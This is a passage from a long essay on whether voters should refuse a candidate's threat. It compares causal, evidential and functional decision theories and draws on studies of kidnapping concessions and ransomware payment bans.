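| 50 | 27% | He wins | 2.7 |
| 51 | 18% | Catastrophe | 182 |
| 52 | 9% | Catastrophe | 91 |
| 53 or more | 0% | – | 0 |

Refusal is most dangerous when refusers have barely enough votes to defeat the blackmailer. The fifty-first refuser raises the average loss from 2.7 to 182, while the fifty-third reduces it to zero.

A voter deciding on a policy does not know how many others will refuse. If she thinks every number from 42 to 52 is equally likely, and the threatener's estimate takes account of her, becoming a refuser reduces the average loss by about 0.9. Adding a refuser is very harmful at one of these eleven numbers, but the eleven steps together reduce the loss from 10 to 0. But if she has good evidence that exactly 50 others will refuse, she should not be the fifty-first.

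### How many voters would have to reason alike

A voter has much more influence over the outcome if others reason as she does, because they will reach the same conclusion. She can then ask what would happen if the whole group refused. To be sure of preventing the threat in this example, the group has to bring the number of refusers to 53. If all the other opponents would yield, the group needs 53 members. It needs 46 if half of the others would refuse anyway, and 25 if four-fifths of them would. In an electorate a million times larger, with the same proportions, the group of 25 would have to be 25 million.

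A group that is slightly too small can be worse than no group, because it may raise the number of refusers only to 51.

Real voters may form groups of this size. The paper *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that a typical voter's decision is correlated with those of many others. People with similar education, backgrounds and homes tend to vote alike, so a voter who turns out for the better candidate has some evidence that people like her are doing the same. This is meant to give followers of EDT a reason to vote even in a state where one candidate is certain to win, because their choice is also evidence about similar people in closely divided states.

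The paper builds on David Lewis's 1979 analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each gain $1,000 by informing on the other, and each gains $1,000,000 if the other stays silent. An EDT prisoner should stay silent if the chance that both make the same choice is above 0.5005. A very weak correlation is enough because she gives up only $1,000 by staying silent. Voters under threat need a strong correlation to justify refusing, because they lose a hundred times more from an unsuccessful refusal than from yielding.

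One objection is that a voter already knows from polls and past elections how others will behave, so her own vote adds almost nothing. The paper argues that such information can reveal correlations as well as hide them. For instance, a voter might discover that she has backed the winner in every past election. Another objection is that whatever brings her to the polls may also bring out the other side, just as defying a threat might rouse the threatener's supporters. According to the paper, this could happen, but the effects on the two sides will rarely cancel out exactly.

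Yudkowsky, in *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, is more doubtful about what EDT implies. Voters have already seen how people like them voted in earlier elections, which he compares to looking inside the transparent box before choosing. He therefore expects EDT to give an individual vote much less importance than LDT. Under LDT, a voter is in effect deciding for everyone who reasons sufficiently like her, and should weigh what the whole group gives up by voting against what its votes would achieve.

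Yudkowsky admits that nobody has worked out how to draw the boundary of such a group, because no two people reason in exactly the same way. A voter might belong to a large group when she decides whether to vote, and to a smaller one when she chooses a candidate. Very few people have heard of LDT, so those who vote because of it may be too few to matter. Or LDT may only remove an objection they had because of CDT, leaving them free to act with the many people who vote for ordinary reasons.

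The same uncertainty applies to refusal. A poll that found a million likely refusers would not show how many of them reasoned like a voter who refuses because of LDT. She might count herself among all the people who think one should never give in to a bully, but ordinary reasoning also leads people to yield to keep their families safe.

The evidence that similar people vote alike also supports FDT less than it supports EDT, because FDT requires voters to share a decision procedure, which demographic data do not show. Two farmers may vote alike because they grow the same crop, even though one decides by following her church's advice and the other by reading the party platforms.

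In *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, Shevlin imagines a much stronger correlation. Forecasters have found one American whose decision whether to vote predicts the winner with 99 per cent reliability, although it does not affect anyone else's decision. It is raining, the polls are about to close, and she is still at home. Almost everybody else has already voted, so on a causal calculation she should stay there, but if she does, she can be nearly certain that her party has lost. Shevlin calls the example unrealistic.

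Once an EDT voter has heard a threat, the correlation between her decision and other voters' decisions gives her no reason to refuse. If Shevlin's voter were deciding whether to yield, and her refusal were near-perfect evidence that the electorate had refused, it would also be near-perfect evidence that the catastrophe was coming. An EDT voter who believes that millions decide as she does therefore has a stronger reason to yield than one who believes she decides alone. Only a theory that counts the threats that refusal would have prevented can treat the correlation as a reason to refuse.

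### The chance that one vote decides

A CDT voter ignores these correlations and asks how likely her own vote is to change the result. According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan put the chance at about one in ten million for a voter in a closely divided state in an American presidential election. It is far lower in a safe state such as New Jersey, where The Economist's forecast gave Joe Biden more than a 99 per cent chance of winning before the 2020 election.

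In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), the philosopher Zach Barnett argues, without relying on detailed election data, that a voter in an election with N citizens has at least a 1/N chance of casting the decisive vote if both candidates have at least a 10 per cent chance of winning.

1. The favourite fails to win a majority of the other votes with a probability of at least 10 per cent.
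2. When favourites fail, they usually do so narrowly. Barnett assumes at least an even chance that the favourite finishes within ten percentage points of her opponent, so there is at least a 5 per cent chance that she gets between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote.
3. That range contains about 50,000 possible vote totals. An exact tie is the total closest to what the polls predict, so it is at least as likely as any of the others.
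4. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5 per cent divided by 50,000, or one in a million.

The limit rises to 5/N when the candidates are equally likely to win. Barnett supports the second step with American Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The polling favourite lost twelve of these races, only one of them by more than ten points.

Other philosophers have reached far smaller estimates. Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122,293,322 voters, each with an independent 50.5 per cent chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion. A vote for her would be worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett replies that treating votes as independent coin tosses makes the result almost certain in advance, whereas real forecasts often miss by a percentage point or more. If each voter's chance were exactly 50 per cent, the same model would make a vote worth over $1 million.

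Suppose 100 million people vote under a threat, each with the losses of the standard case, and a single vote has one chance in 100 million of deciding the result. Each person would lose 990 more in the catastrophe than by yielding, so a CDT voter who cares only about herself can expect to save about 0.00001 by voting to yield. Even a slight pleasure in defying the threatener would outweigh this, so selfish voters might refuse in large numbers even if each would have yielded as a dictator. If she cares equally about everyone, she counts the savings of all 100 million people, and her expected saving rises to 990. She then has as strong a reason to yield as if she were deciding only for herself and her choice were certain to take effect.

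### What happens when governments refuse kidnappers

The refusal condition depends heavily on b/a, the number of threats that refusers face for each threat that yielders face. No data seem to exist on how often candidates threaten electorates known to refuse, but researchers have studied governments that refuse to pay kidnappers.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that concessions encourage kidnapping. They used a statistical model of how often kidnappings occur, which allows the underlying rate to shift at particular dates. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries believed to pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978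 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

These groups did not consistently yield or consistently refuse. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, reports how often kidnappers in the study obtained concessions.

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
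| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries believed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even people who kidnapped Americans sometimes got what they wanted, often from other governments. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, against its own policy.

Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters kidnappers. In a global database of terrorism from 1970 to 2016, he counts 356 American victims, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. So the two countries with the clearest policies of refusal had the most victims. This might be because more Americans and Britons live in dangerous places, or because terrorists object to their countries' foreign policies. The totals are also small, about eight Americans a year, and nobody can observe how many more kidnappings there would have been if the United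 States had paid.

Other researchers agree with Jenkins. In a 2015 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little evidence that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality, and concluded that kidnappers often take whoever they happen to find. New America's 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

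The policy makes more difference to people who are already hostages. According to New America, 81 per cent of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33 per cent of British and 25 per cent of American hostages. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. Some of this difference probably reflects hatred of the United States, but it also fits the usual pattern, in which refusal harms people already under threat and any benefit goes to people who are never kidnapped.

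According to Good Authority, a political science website, several think tanks find that refusing concessions does not deter hostage-taking, while a limited academic literature suggests that making concessions encourages it. Both could be true, since Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if concessions had been more frequent, while the other studies mostly compare how many people kidnappers took from each country. But the studies also disagree about whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Jenkins points out that many of the later kidnappings took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

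Jenkins writes that refusal might fail to deter kidnappers. They may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care because they want publicity or an excuse to kill. They may also change targets. When Argentina's government refused to deal with guerrillas in the 1970s, the guerrillas turned to companies, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

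Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organizations does most to reduce kidnapping. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, and they attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists among the groups. Their finding does not directly contradict Jenkins, since killing some kidnappers is different from destroying their group.

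### Bans on paying ransoms

A government can try to make refusal more credible by banning its citizens from paying. Italy and Colombia both banned ransom payments for a time, which Jenkins says had little apparent effect. According to Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022), such bans do not work, victims' families get no support from the state, and people report fewer kidnappings. If people keep paying in secret, kidnappers have no reason to stop.

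Governments are now considering similar bans for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays. Britain plans to prohibit payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that 72 per cent of respondents to the government's proposal supported the ban, and 60 per cent believed it would deter attacks on these organizations. These figures reflect opinion rather than the measured effect of a ban. PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as Hackers Grow Bolder* (2026) reports that the ban was still only a plan in July 2026.

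North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying ransoms. StateScoop, a news site that covers state government technology, described these laws as untested when they were new. More recent accounts still include no measured effect on the number of attacks.

Public support for refusal does not show that people will refuse. Covington (2026), another law firm, cites a British government estimate that over half of the country's businesses have a policy of not paying ransoms. But Horton (2025), in *Ransomware payment ban*, reports a survey by the security company Semperis in which 69 per cent of private companies, and 83 per cent of government and public-sector organizations, had paid attackers in the past year. Most private firms supported a ban for the public sector but said they would defy one that applied to them. An attacker who saw these figures would have good reason to disregard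 policies against paying.

### What this evidence implies for elections

A candidate might be easier to deter than a kidnapper. He knows which electorate he faces, can poll it, and cannot replace it with a more compliant one. He also wants to win office, and voters who refuse deny him that, while a kidnapper who gets no ransom may still get publicity.

But refusal is harder to establish in an election. A government can decide not to pay and announce it, whereas voters have to refuse separately and in secret. Electoral threats are also too rare for an electorate to build much of a record of refusing. A ban on yielding would amount to a ban on voting for the threatener, and it would be impossible to enforce because nobody may check how an individual voted.

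These studies also measure ordinary deterrence, in which past concessions influence future kidnappers, so a follower of CDT can accept all their findings. The findings do not show that refusal is worthwhile when a threat will never recur, or that a vote should count as the cause of an earlier prediction.

Even if yielding increased electoral threats by 87 per cent, the highest estimate in Brandt and colleagues' study, refusers would still face about 53 threats for every 100 that yielders faced. In the standard case, but with follow-through uncertain, refusal would be the better policy only if the candidate followed through after fewer than 1.9 per cent of refusals. If yielding left a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, that limit would be about 11 per cent. The difference between always yielding and always refusing might be larger than the difference between the countries studied, which all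 made some concessions and refused many demands. But refusal would have to make threats a hundred times rarer to be worthwhile against a candidate who was sure to follow through and would keep the peace if he won.

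## Whether refusal is still rational once the threat has been made

Suppose the threatener predicts well enough for refusal to be the better policy. If he recognizes both yielders and refusers 99.9 per cent of the time, voters who refuse lose 1 on average in the standard case, and voters who yield lose 9.99. Now suppose he has made his threat anyway, and a voter in the booth knows he will carry it out if she refuses. Assume again, for the moment, that she decides for the whole electorate, so her refusal would bring about the catastrophe. Does the better average still give her a reason to refuse?

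### Choosing a certain loss

The blogger omnizoid thinks refusal is no longer rational once the threat has been made. He imagines a blackmailer who each year threatens to reveal one person's most embarrassing secrets to the whole world unless she pays a dollar. The chance that the blackmailer has picked someone who would refuse is one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). In omnizoid's view, a victim who has heard the threat would be crazy not to pay.

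In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defends refusal, adding the assumptions that the blackmailer predicts the victim's choice by running her own decision procedure and that exposure would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. A victim who would pay then almost certainly loses $1, while one who would refuse loses, on average, a million dollars divided by a googol. But if the blackmailer threatens everyone and hardly anyone refuses, Heighn agrees that FDT tells the victim to pay, because refusing would not have protected her. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replies that someone who already faces a choice should care only about what she can get from her act, not about which kind of agent does better on average.

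William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme example, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100, and taking Left, which contains a bomb, will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody can learn from what she does. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this choice and left the box empty.

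MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who knows the state of the world and what she will get from each act should choose the act that gives her the most. The voter in the booth also violates it if she refuses, since she knows she will lose 1,000 by refusing and only 10 by yielding.

Heighn replies that Left is the right choice unless the agent values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, because it saves her $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. The agent's decision procedure also runs twice, once in the predictor's head and once in front of the boxes, a point Heighn repeats in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT by appealing to this shared procedure.

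Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, pointed out that the case does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, she takes it, so a real agent who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake. UDT then recommends Right. Taking Left makes sense only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* restates the case so that she does. The distinction also matters in elections. A candidate who forecasts only how people would vote without a threat doesn't learn how they would respond to one, so their willingness to refuse cannot deter him. In the standard case, he forecasts their response to the threat.

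### When the threatener really has made a mistake

Nate Soares defended FDT more generally in a conversation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017. He thinks the purpose of a decision theory is to make bad outcomes impossible, or at least very unlikely, by making them inconsistent with how the agent would behave. In one example, an agent can take either $1 or $100. She is told she will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she will need $1,000 of medical care. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that the ray had struck her. A CDT agent takes the $100, which shows that what she was told is false.

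A perfect predictor imagines voters hearing his threat before he decides whether to make it. If they would refuse, he doesn't make it, and the situation he imagined never arises. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Refusing never makes a threat disappear after voters have heard it, but their willingness to refuse would have kept the predictor from making it.

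If the threatener is fallible, voters can receive a threat and still refuse without contradiction. Voters who refuse are threatened in one election out of a thousand, and their refusal then causes the catastrophe. Soares's argument can therefore show only that the same policy would have protected voters in the other 999 elections, not that refusing prevents any harm in this one.

Abram Demski, another decision theorist, compares critics of FDT to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, he argues that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it. One can then judge a theory by how its followers do on average, including those luckier than the agent in Bomb.

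The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost, while the voter can still avoid most of her loss. The voter is more like someone deciding whether to pay a lost bet. Suppose a good predictor offers her a fair coin toss in which she can win $2 or lose $1. If she wins, he pays her only if he predicted that she would pay after losing. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average, and someone who would not pay gains nothing. But under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, anyone who loses the toss should keep her dollar. People who think she should pay already reject the principle, although far less is at stake than in Bomb.

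The voter also does not know whether the threatener has made a mistake until she decides, because he predicted that she would yield and was wrong only if she refuses. A defender of FDT can therefore deny that she already knows she is in the one unlucky election out of a thousand. But a defender of CDT needs to assume only that she knows the threat has been made and what she will lose by each vote.

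Hearing the threat should also make her doubt that he predicts so well. If she is sure she would refuse, a good predictor would be very unlikely to threaten her, so the threat is evidence that he threatens everybody. Suppose she previously thought there was a 1 per cent chance that he threatens everybody, and a good predictor has a 0.1 per cent chance of threatening someone who would refuse. She should now think the chance that he threatens everybody is about 91 per cent, which is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001).

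Even by the standards of FDT, she should then yield. With that 1 per cent chance included, she loses 10.99 on average if her policy is to refuse and 9.99 if it is to yield. Refusal is better only if the chance that he threatens everybody is below about 0.9 per cent. Schwarz accepts a similar point about his $1 blackmailer. He told a reader that FDT may recommend paying a fallible blackmailer, though it still recommends refusing some who are highly reliable but imperfect.

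### Good dispositions and bad acts

Critics of FDT can accept that it is good to be the kind of voter who refuses and still deny that refusing is rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases *rational irrationality*. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens a man's children, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational.

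MacAskill thinks a defender of CDT can evaluate dispositions and acts separately, by asking what each causes. He objects to the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when the disposition is rational and the act is not. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT with CDT as if both theories evaluated the same thing.

Schwarz makes a similar distinction between two ways of measuring success. FDT agents may do better over their lives because fewer people blackmail them, but he prefers to compare how agents do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. CDT agents generally do better by that measure. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, rejects the distinction, arguing that it is wise to do something in a given situation if and only if it is wise to be someone who does it.

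Schwarz also doubts that FDT always gives people the best dispositions. In his example, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Someone in the same position who follows CDT has no children and is happier.

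Heighn thinks Schwarz's example is unfair because it assumes that the father followed FDT, whatever theory the son follows. If the father always follows the same theory as his son, FDT agents exist and are miserable, while CDT agents do not exist. Soares likewise excludes problems that reward or punish people for their decision theory rather than their actions. But the example does show a strange implication of FDT. Voters might have a reason to refuse because their grandparents, reasoning the same way, once kept the country free by refusing, even if the present threatener knows nothing about how the voters reason.

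David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who were not defending FDT, also tried to connect rational dispositions with rational acts. Gauthier's *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. She benefits because others can partly see her disposition and are more willing to deal with her. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for her to keep cooperating. Schwarz noted that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned in the paper he refereed.

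McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the best plan available and then carries it out, even if she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. A voter who had planned to refuse would therefore have a reason to refuse in the booth. But this is less help to a voter who had never considered a threat, because she has no plan to carry out.

Gauthier's view may not help even a voter who planned to refuse. The blog post *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes his view as allowing people to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. The hitchhiker in the desert should keep her commitment to pay the driver, because she would have died without it. But the agent in Bomb should take Right and pay the $100. The voter is in the same position as the agent in Bomb. She would have lost 10 if she had never committed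 to refuse, and will lose 1,000 if she keeps her commitment. Gauthier's view therefore allows her to yield, but a threatener who predicts accurately would foresee that, so her commitment would not have deterred him.

### What it costs to avoid a known loss

Flo's essay defends FDT by arguing that its main rivals have equally strange implications. It shows that, given some modest assumptions about preferences, no theory can satisfy all three of these principles:

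- If an agent would prefer one act to another whatever she learned about facts her choice cannot affect, she should prefer it before she learns them.
- An agent should not choose an option that forces her to accept one result if another option guarantees that she can get a better one.
- An agent should not choose an act if she is certain that another act would have a better result.

Followers of EDT violate the first principle, and followers of CDT violate the second. Followers of FDT violate the third, as does the voter who refuses in the booth.

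Flo illustrates the problem for CDT with a case adapted from the philosopher Jack Spencer. An agent can choose one of three boxes, and Box 3 always contains $40. If an accurate predictor expects her to choose Box 3, he puts $50 in each of Boxes 1 and 2. If he expects her to choose one of those two, he leaves it empty and puts $100 in the other.

Boxes 1 and 2 always contain $100 between them, so whatever the agent believes about the prediction, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more, which is better than $40. If she follows CDT, she chooses one of these two boxes, and the predictor has nearly always left the one she chooses empty.

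Now suppose that before the predictor makes his forecast, a CDT agent can either take $10 and leave or enter the room with the boxes. She knows that she would probably end up with nothing if she entered, so she takes the $10. Yet she could have entered and taken $40 from Box 3.

A defender of CDT might advise her to enter the room with a firm plan to choose Box 3 and then carry it out, a strategy called resolute choice. But an equally resolute agent could take only the full box in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, leaving behind $1,000 that she can see. If resoluteness justifies leaving the money, Guaranteed Payoffs is no longer a decisive objection to FDT.

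The essay does not show that the voter should refuse. A defender of CDT can accept losing the $10 to keep a principle he finds more plausible, especially since few people meet such a predictor. Flo also acknowledges that someone who rejects the third principle may prefer Gauthier's view to FDT, and on Gauthier's view the voter may yield.

### When the problem begins with the threat

Another objection is that the voter is already under threat when she has to choose, so the elections in which the threatener stayed silent are no longer possible outcomes. All the benefits of refusing lie in those elections. On this view, FDT requires her to make a sacrifice for a larger agent, made up of every version of herself in every possible world, and she cannot receive any of the benefits that the other versions enjoy.

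To justify a policy of refusing, the voter only needs to compare how likely the threatener would have been to make the threat under that policy and under a policy of yielding, and she can do this even if these other worlds do not exist. He made the threat before she voted, but he made it because of how he expected her to vote. If she treats every threat as fixed once she has heard it, a threatener can always exploit her by speaking first.

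A follower of CDT might agree to act like an FDT agent in problems that begin in the future, but not in those that have already begun. Soares answers with the example of retro blackmail, in which the blackmailer obtains the agent's code before the agent can commit itself. He thinks most people will find it undesirable for the agent to pay. But he concedes that a consistent follower of CDT has no reason to change her mind, since she wants to use CDT for problems that began in her past.

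"The threat has been made" can mean two things. It may mean only that the voter has heard the threat, in which case the threatener might have stayed silent if her policy had been to refuse. Or it may mean that he would have made the threat whatever her policy was, in which case she should yield under FDT and UDT too.

A defender of CDT can still say that what the voter has heard is enough to settle what she should do. Schwarz thinks the right choice in a situation generally doesn't depend on how the situation came about, and he has found no convincing argument to the contrary.

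MacAskill worries that judging choices by earlier beliefs means ignoring later evidence. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. If she judges by her earlier beliefs, it seems she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that even by those beliefs, the best policy was to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer. Voters can likewise resolve to refuse a candidate who threatens only people he expects to yield, and to elect one who turns out to prefer war to defeat.

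*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay on Substack and LessWrong, questions whether the threat depends on the voter's procedure. It repeats MacAskill's Bomb objection but mainly objects that FDT gives no definite advice. The essay argues that unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure, there is no fact about what he would have predicted in an impossible world where that procedure had a different output. FDT could use ordinary correlations instead, but then it would give the wrong advice in the smoking case.

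MacAskill had already argued that there may be no definite answer to whether even two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. If the minus sign means "positive" in that country, the calculators do the same sum and write the answer differently, but if it has its usual meaning, they do different sums. One possible reply is that the difference in notation does not matter, since anyone who works out one calculator's output can infer the other's. Demski adds that defenders of CDT also have to assume a causal structure before they can apply their theory.

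The objection is more serious for real elections than for Bomb, where the predictor runs a simulation. A candidate relies on polls and past results, which only partly reflect how voters reason about threats. The published theory of FDT does not specify exactly how much his forecast must depend on their reasoning for refusal to be rational.

### People who did not choose the risk

The agent in Bomb is alone in the universe, and most of the blackmail victims discussed so far risk only their own money or reputations. A voter who refuses also puts other people in danger, including children and people who would have yielded. Her policy helps in elections where the threatener stays silent, but it harms the people living through this election, where the threat has already been made.

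FDT does not assume that voters are selfish, so a defender of the theory might reply that the voter should count everyone's welfare in her payoffs. If a million people each have the payoffs in the standard case, this makes everything at stake a million times larger but leaves the ratios the same. Yielding still has the smaller loss after the threat, and refusal is still the better policy before it. A voter who cares about everyone therefore makes the same choice as a selfish one who decides for the whole electorate, whichever theory she follows.

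The total can also obscure who bears the risk. Suppose the catastrophe is an uprising that would affect only one province, with a tenth of the population. Each person there would lose 10,000, so the average loss across the country would still be 1,000. If the threatener's accuracy is 99.9 per cent, a policy of refusal reduces the country's average loss from 9.99 to 1. But people in the province lose 10 on average if the country refuses and 9.99 if it yields, so they have no reason to support refusal even before the threat is made. If a voter gave the province's losses enough extra weight, yielding would become the better policy.

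If everyone faces the same risk, they could all have agreed beforehand to refuse, but that does not necessarily make it right to refuse when the catastrophe is about to happen. Parents may reasonably accept a vaccine that kills one child in a million and saves many more, but a doctor should not give it to a child she knows it will kill. The doctor can make an exception without depriving other children of protection. If the voter made exceptions for real threats, however, an accurate threatener would foresee this, and her policy would no longer deter him.

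People may also care more about those who are actually in danger than about what would have happened in other circumstances. Wei Dai discussed a selfish version of this concern in his comments on Bomb. An agent might care only about the version of herself she turns out to be, and not about a simulated copy or herself in a different outcome. UDT cannot accommodate this, because it evaluates whole histories of the world by a standard that does not change with what the agent observes.

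A voter might have the same attitude towards her compatriots. Before the threat, she weighs their welfare in each possible outcome by its probability. After the threat, she cares only about what will happen to them now that it has been made. Adding their welfare to a fixed set of payoffs answers the narrower complaint that refusal is selfish, but it does not fully answer the objection because fixed payoffs cannot represent this change.

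Wei Dai thinks that people seem to have values of this kind and that decision theorists do not yet know how to deal with them. In the comments on omnizoid's reply to Heighn, he argues that returning to CDT would not solve the problem, because people who could change themselves in advance would have reason to give up both CDT and these values. The voter in the booth may answer that she has not changed herself and that the people around her are in danger.

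### What the word "rational" applies to

Some of the disagreement is about what "rational" means. omnizoid uses it for what it is wise to do in a particular situation, and accepts that it can be better to be someone who acts irrationally. He makes this distinction the main issue in his final post in the debate, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn calls an act rational if it comes from the best decision procedure. Both sides could avoid this part of the dispute by agreeing that the voter who refuses has the best disposition but performs the act with the worse consequences, as long as "consequences" means what her vote causes.

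But new definitions do not settle how the voter should mark her ballot. She cannot be protected by being a refuser if she plans to yield to any threat she hears. She has to decide whether to give weight to outcomes that were possible before the threat but that she now knows did not happen. She would under FDT and UDT, but not under CDT or EDT.

People who follow FDT do better than people who follow CDT if we compare everyone the threatener might have threatened, but worse if we compare only those he did threaten. The two sides disagree about which group is relevant, so the comparison does not settle whether refusal is still rational once the threat has been made. Schwarz believes the voter should yield, but he admits that neither side can prove its answer from premises the other would accept.

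## Threateners who commit themselves not to be deterred

The argument for refusal relies on the voters' policy influencing the threatener, who studies them and makes the threat only if he expects them to yield. But he could choose a policy too. If he resolved to make the threat regardless of what he expected, and to carry it out if they refused, their willingness to refuse would no longer protect them.

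### Two stable outcomes

Suppose the threatener chooses between never threatening and always threatening, and always carries out a refused threat. The voters choose between yielding to every threat and refusing every threat. Each cell lists his payoff first and theirs second, using the numbers from the standard case.

| | Voters yield | Voters refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He always threatens | 5, −10 | −20, −1,000 |
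| He never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two of these four pairs of policies are Nash equilibria. If he always threatens and they yield, he would give up 5 by stopping, and they would lose 1,000 instead of 10 by refusing. If he never threatens and they refuse, he would lose 20 by starting, and they would gain nothing by switching to yielding. He prefers the first equilibrium and they prefer the second. If each side holds out for the equilibrium it prefers, he threatens, they refuse, and the catastrophe happens.

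The peaceful equilibrium looks fragile. In this table, voters never do worse by yielding than by refusing, and they do much better if there is any chance that he threatens them regardless. Yielding therefore *weakly dominates* refusing. Game theorists often discard equilibria that rely on dominated policies, which here would leave only the equilibrium in which he wins by threats.

However, the table omits the threatener's policy in the standard case, which is to make the threat only if he predicts that the voters will yield. This policy gets him 5 from yielders and 0 from refusers, so for him it weakly dominates the other two. Voters who know that he follows it lose 10 by yielding and nothing by refusing, so they refuse, and he gets 0. He would get 5 if he ignored his predictions and let the voters know it, so he would be better off if he could not tell yielders from refusers.

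FDT and UDT do not determine which equilibrium the two sides reach, because each side wants the other to adapt. Under either theory, voters should refuse if the threatener's policy depends on theirs and yield if it does not. A threatener who follows the same theory should always threaten if the voters' policy depends on his.

### Why the Countess did not commit herself first

Yudkowsky's model of the Baron and the Countess shows what a blackmailer gains if his victim is the one who adapts. Each of them loses 100 if their affair becomes public, and she can pay him 10 to keep quiet. The Baron can adopt one of four rules, which are to reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay, only if she does, in either case, or in neither. He imagines adopting each rule and assumes she would recognize it and respond as well as she could. She would pay only under the first rule, so he adopts it.

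The Baron wins because the Countess treats his rule as fixed, while he treats her response as something his rule can influence. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two people cannot both hold this vantage over each other, because each would have to settle on a rule before the other did.

Readers of the story asked why the Countess could not have committed herself beforehand never to pay. The model allows this. It describes a Countess who adapts to the Baron, but a different Countess might have made him adapt to her. The standard case stipulates that the threatener looks at how the voters decide and then chooses what to do, which gives the voters the better position.

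One reader suggested a more careful rule for the Countess. She would pay only a blackmailer who would have threatened even a woman certain to refuse, and she would not pay if somebody had made him that way to profit from her exception. Voters might want a similar rule, because a simple exception for undeterrable candidates would encourage others to become undeterrable.

Suppose some undeterrable candidates are fanatics, who would threaten any electorate, and others are opportunists, who made themselves undeterrable because voters yield to such people. If voters refuse everyone, they lose 1,000 to each fanatic and nothing to opportunists, who no longer have a reason to become undeterrable. If they yield to both kinds, they lose 10 to each candidate. Refusing everyone is therefore better only if yielding would attract more than 99 opportunists for every fanatic. The reader's rule of yielding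 only to fanatics would be better than either policy, since voters would lose 10 to each fanatic and nothing to opportunists. But voters would have to know why a candidate had become undeterrable, and an opportunist would pretend to be a fanatic.

In the story, the Countess also has a brother, the Archduke, who could threaten to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. A court that can punish candidates for making threats might play the same part in an election. A penalty that lowers the threatener's payoff by more than 5 would make even a successful threat unprofitable, so voters would not have to be brave. But the court itself would have to be immune to threats, and a candidate with a private army might threaten the judges as well as the voters.

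### Can the argument be turned round?

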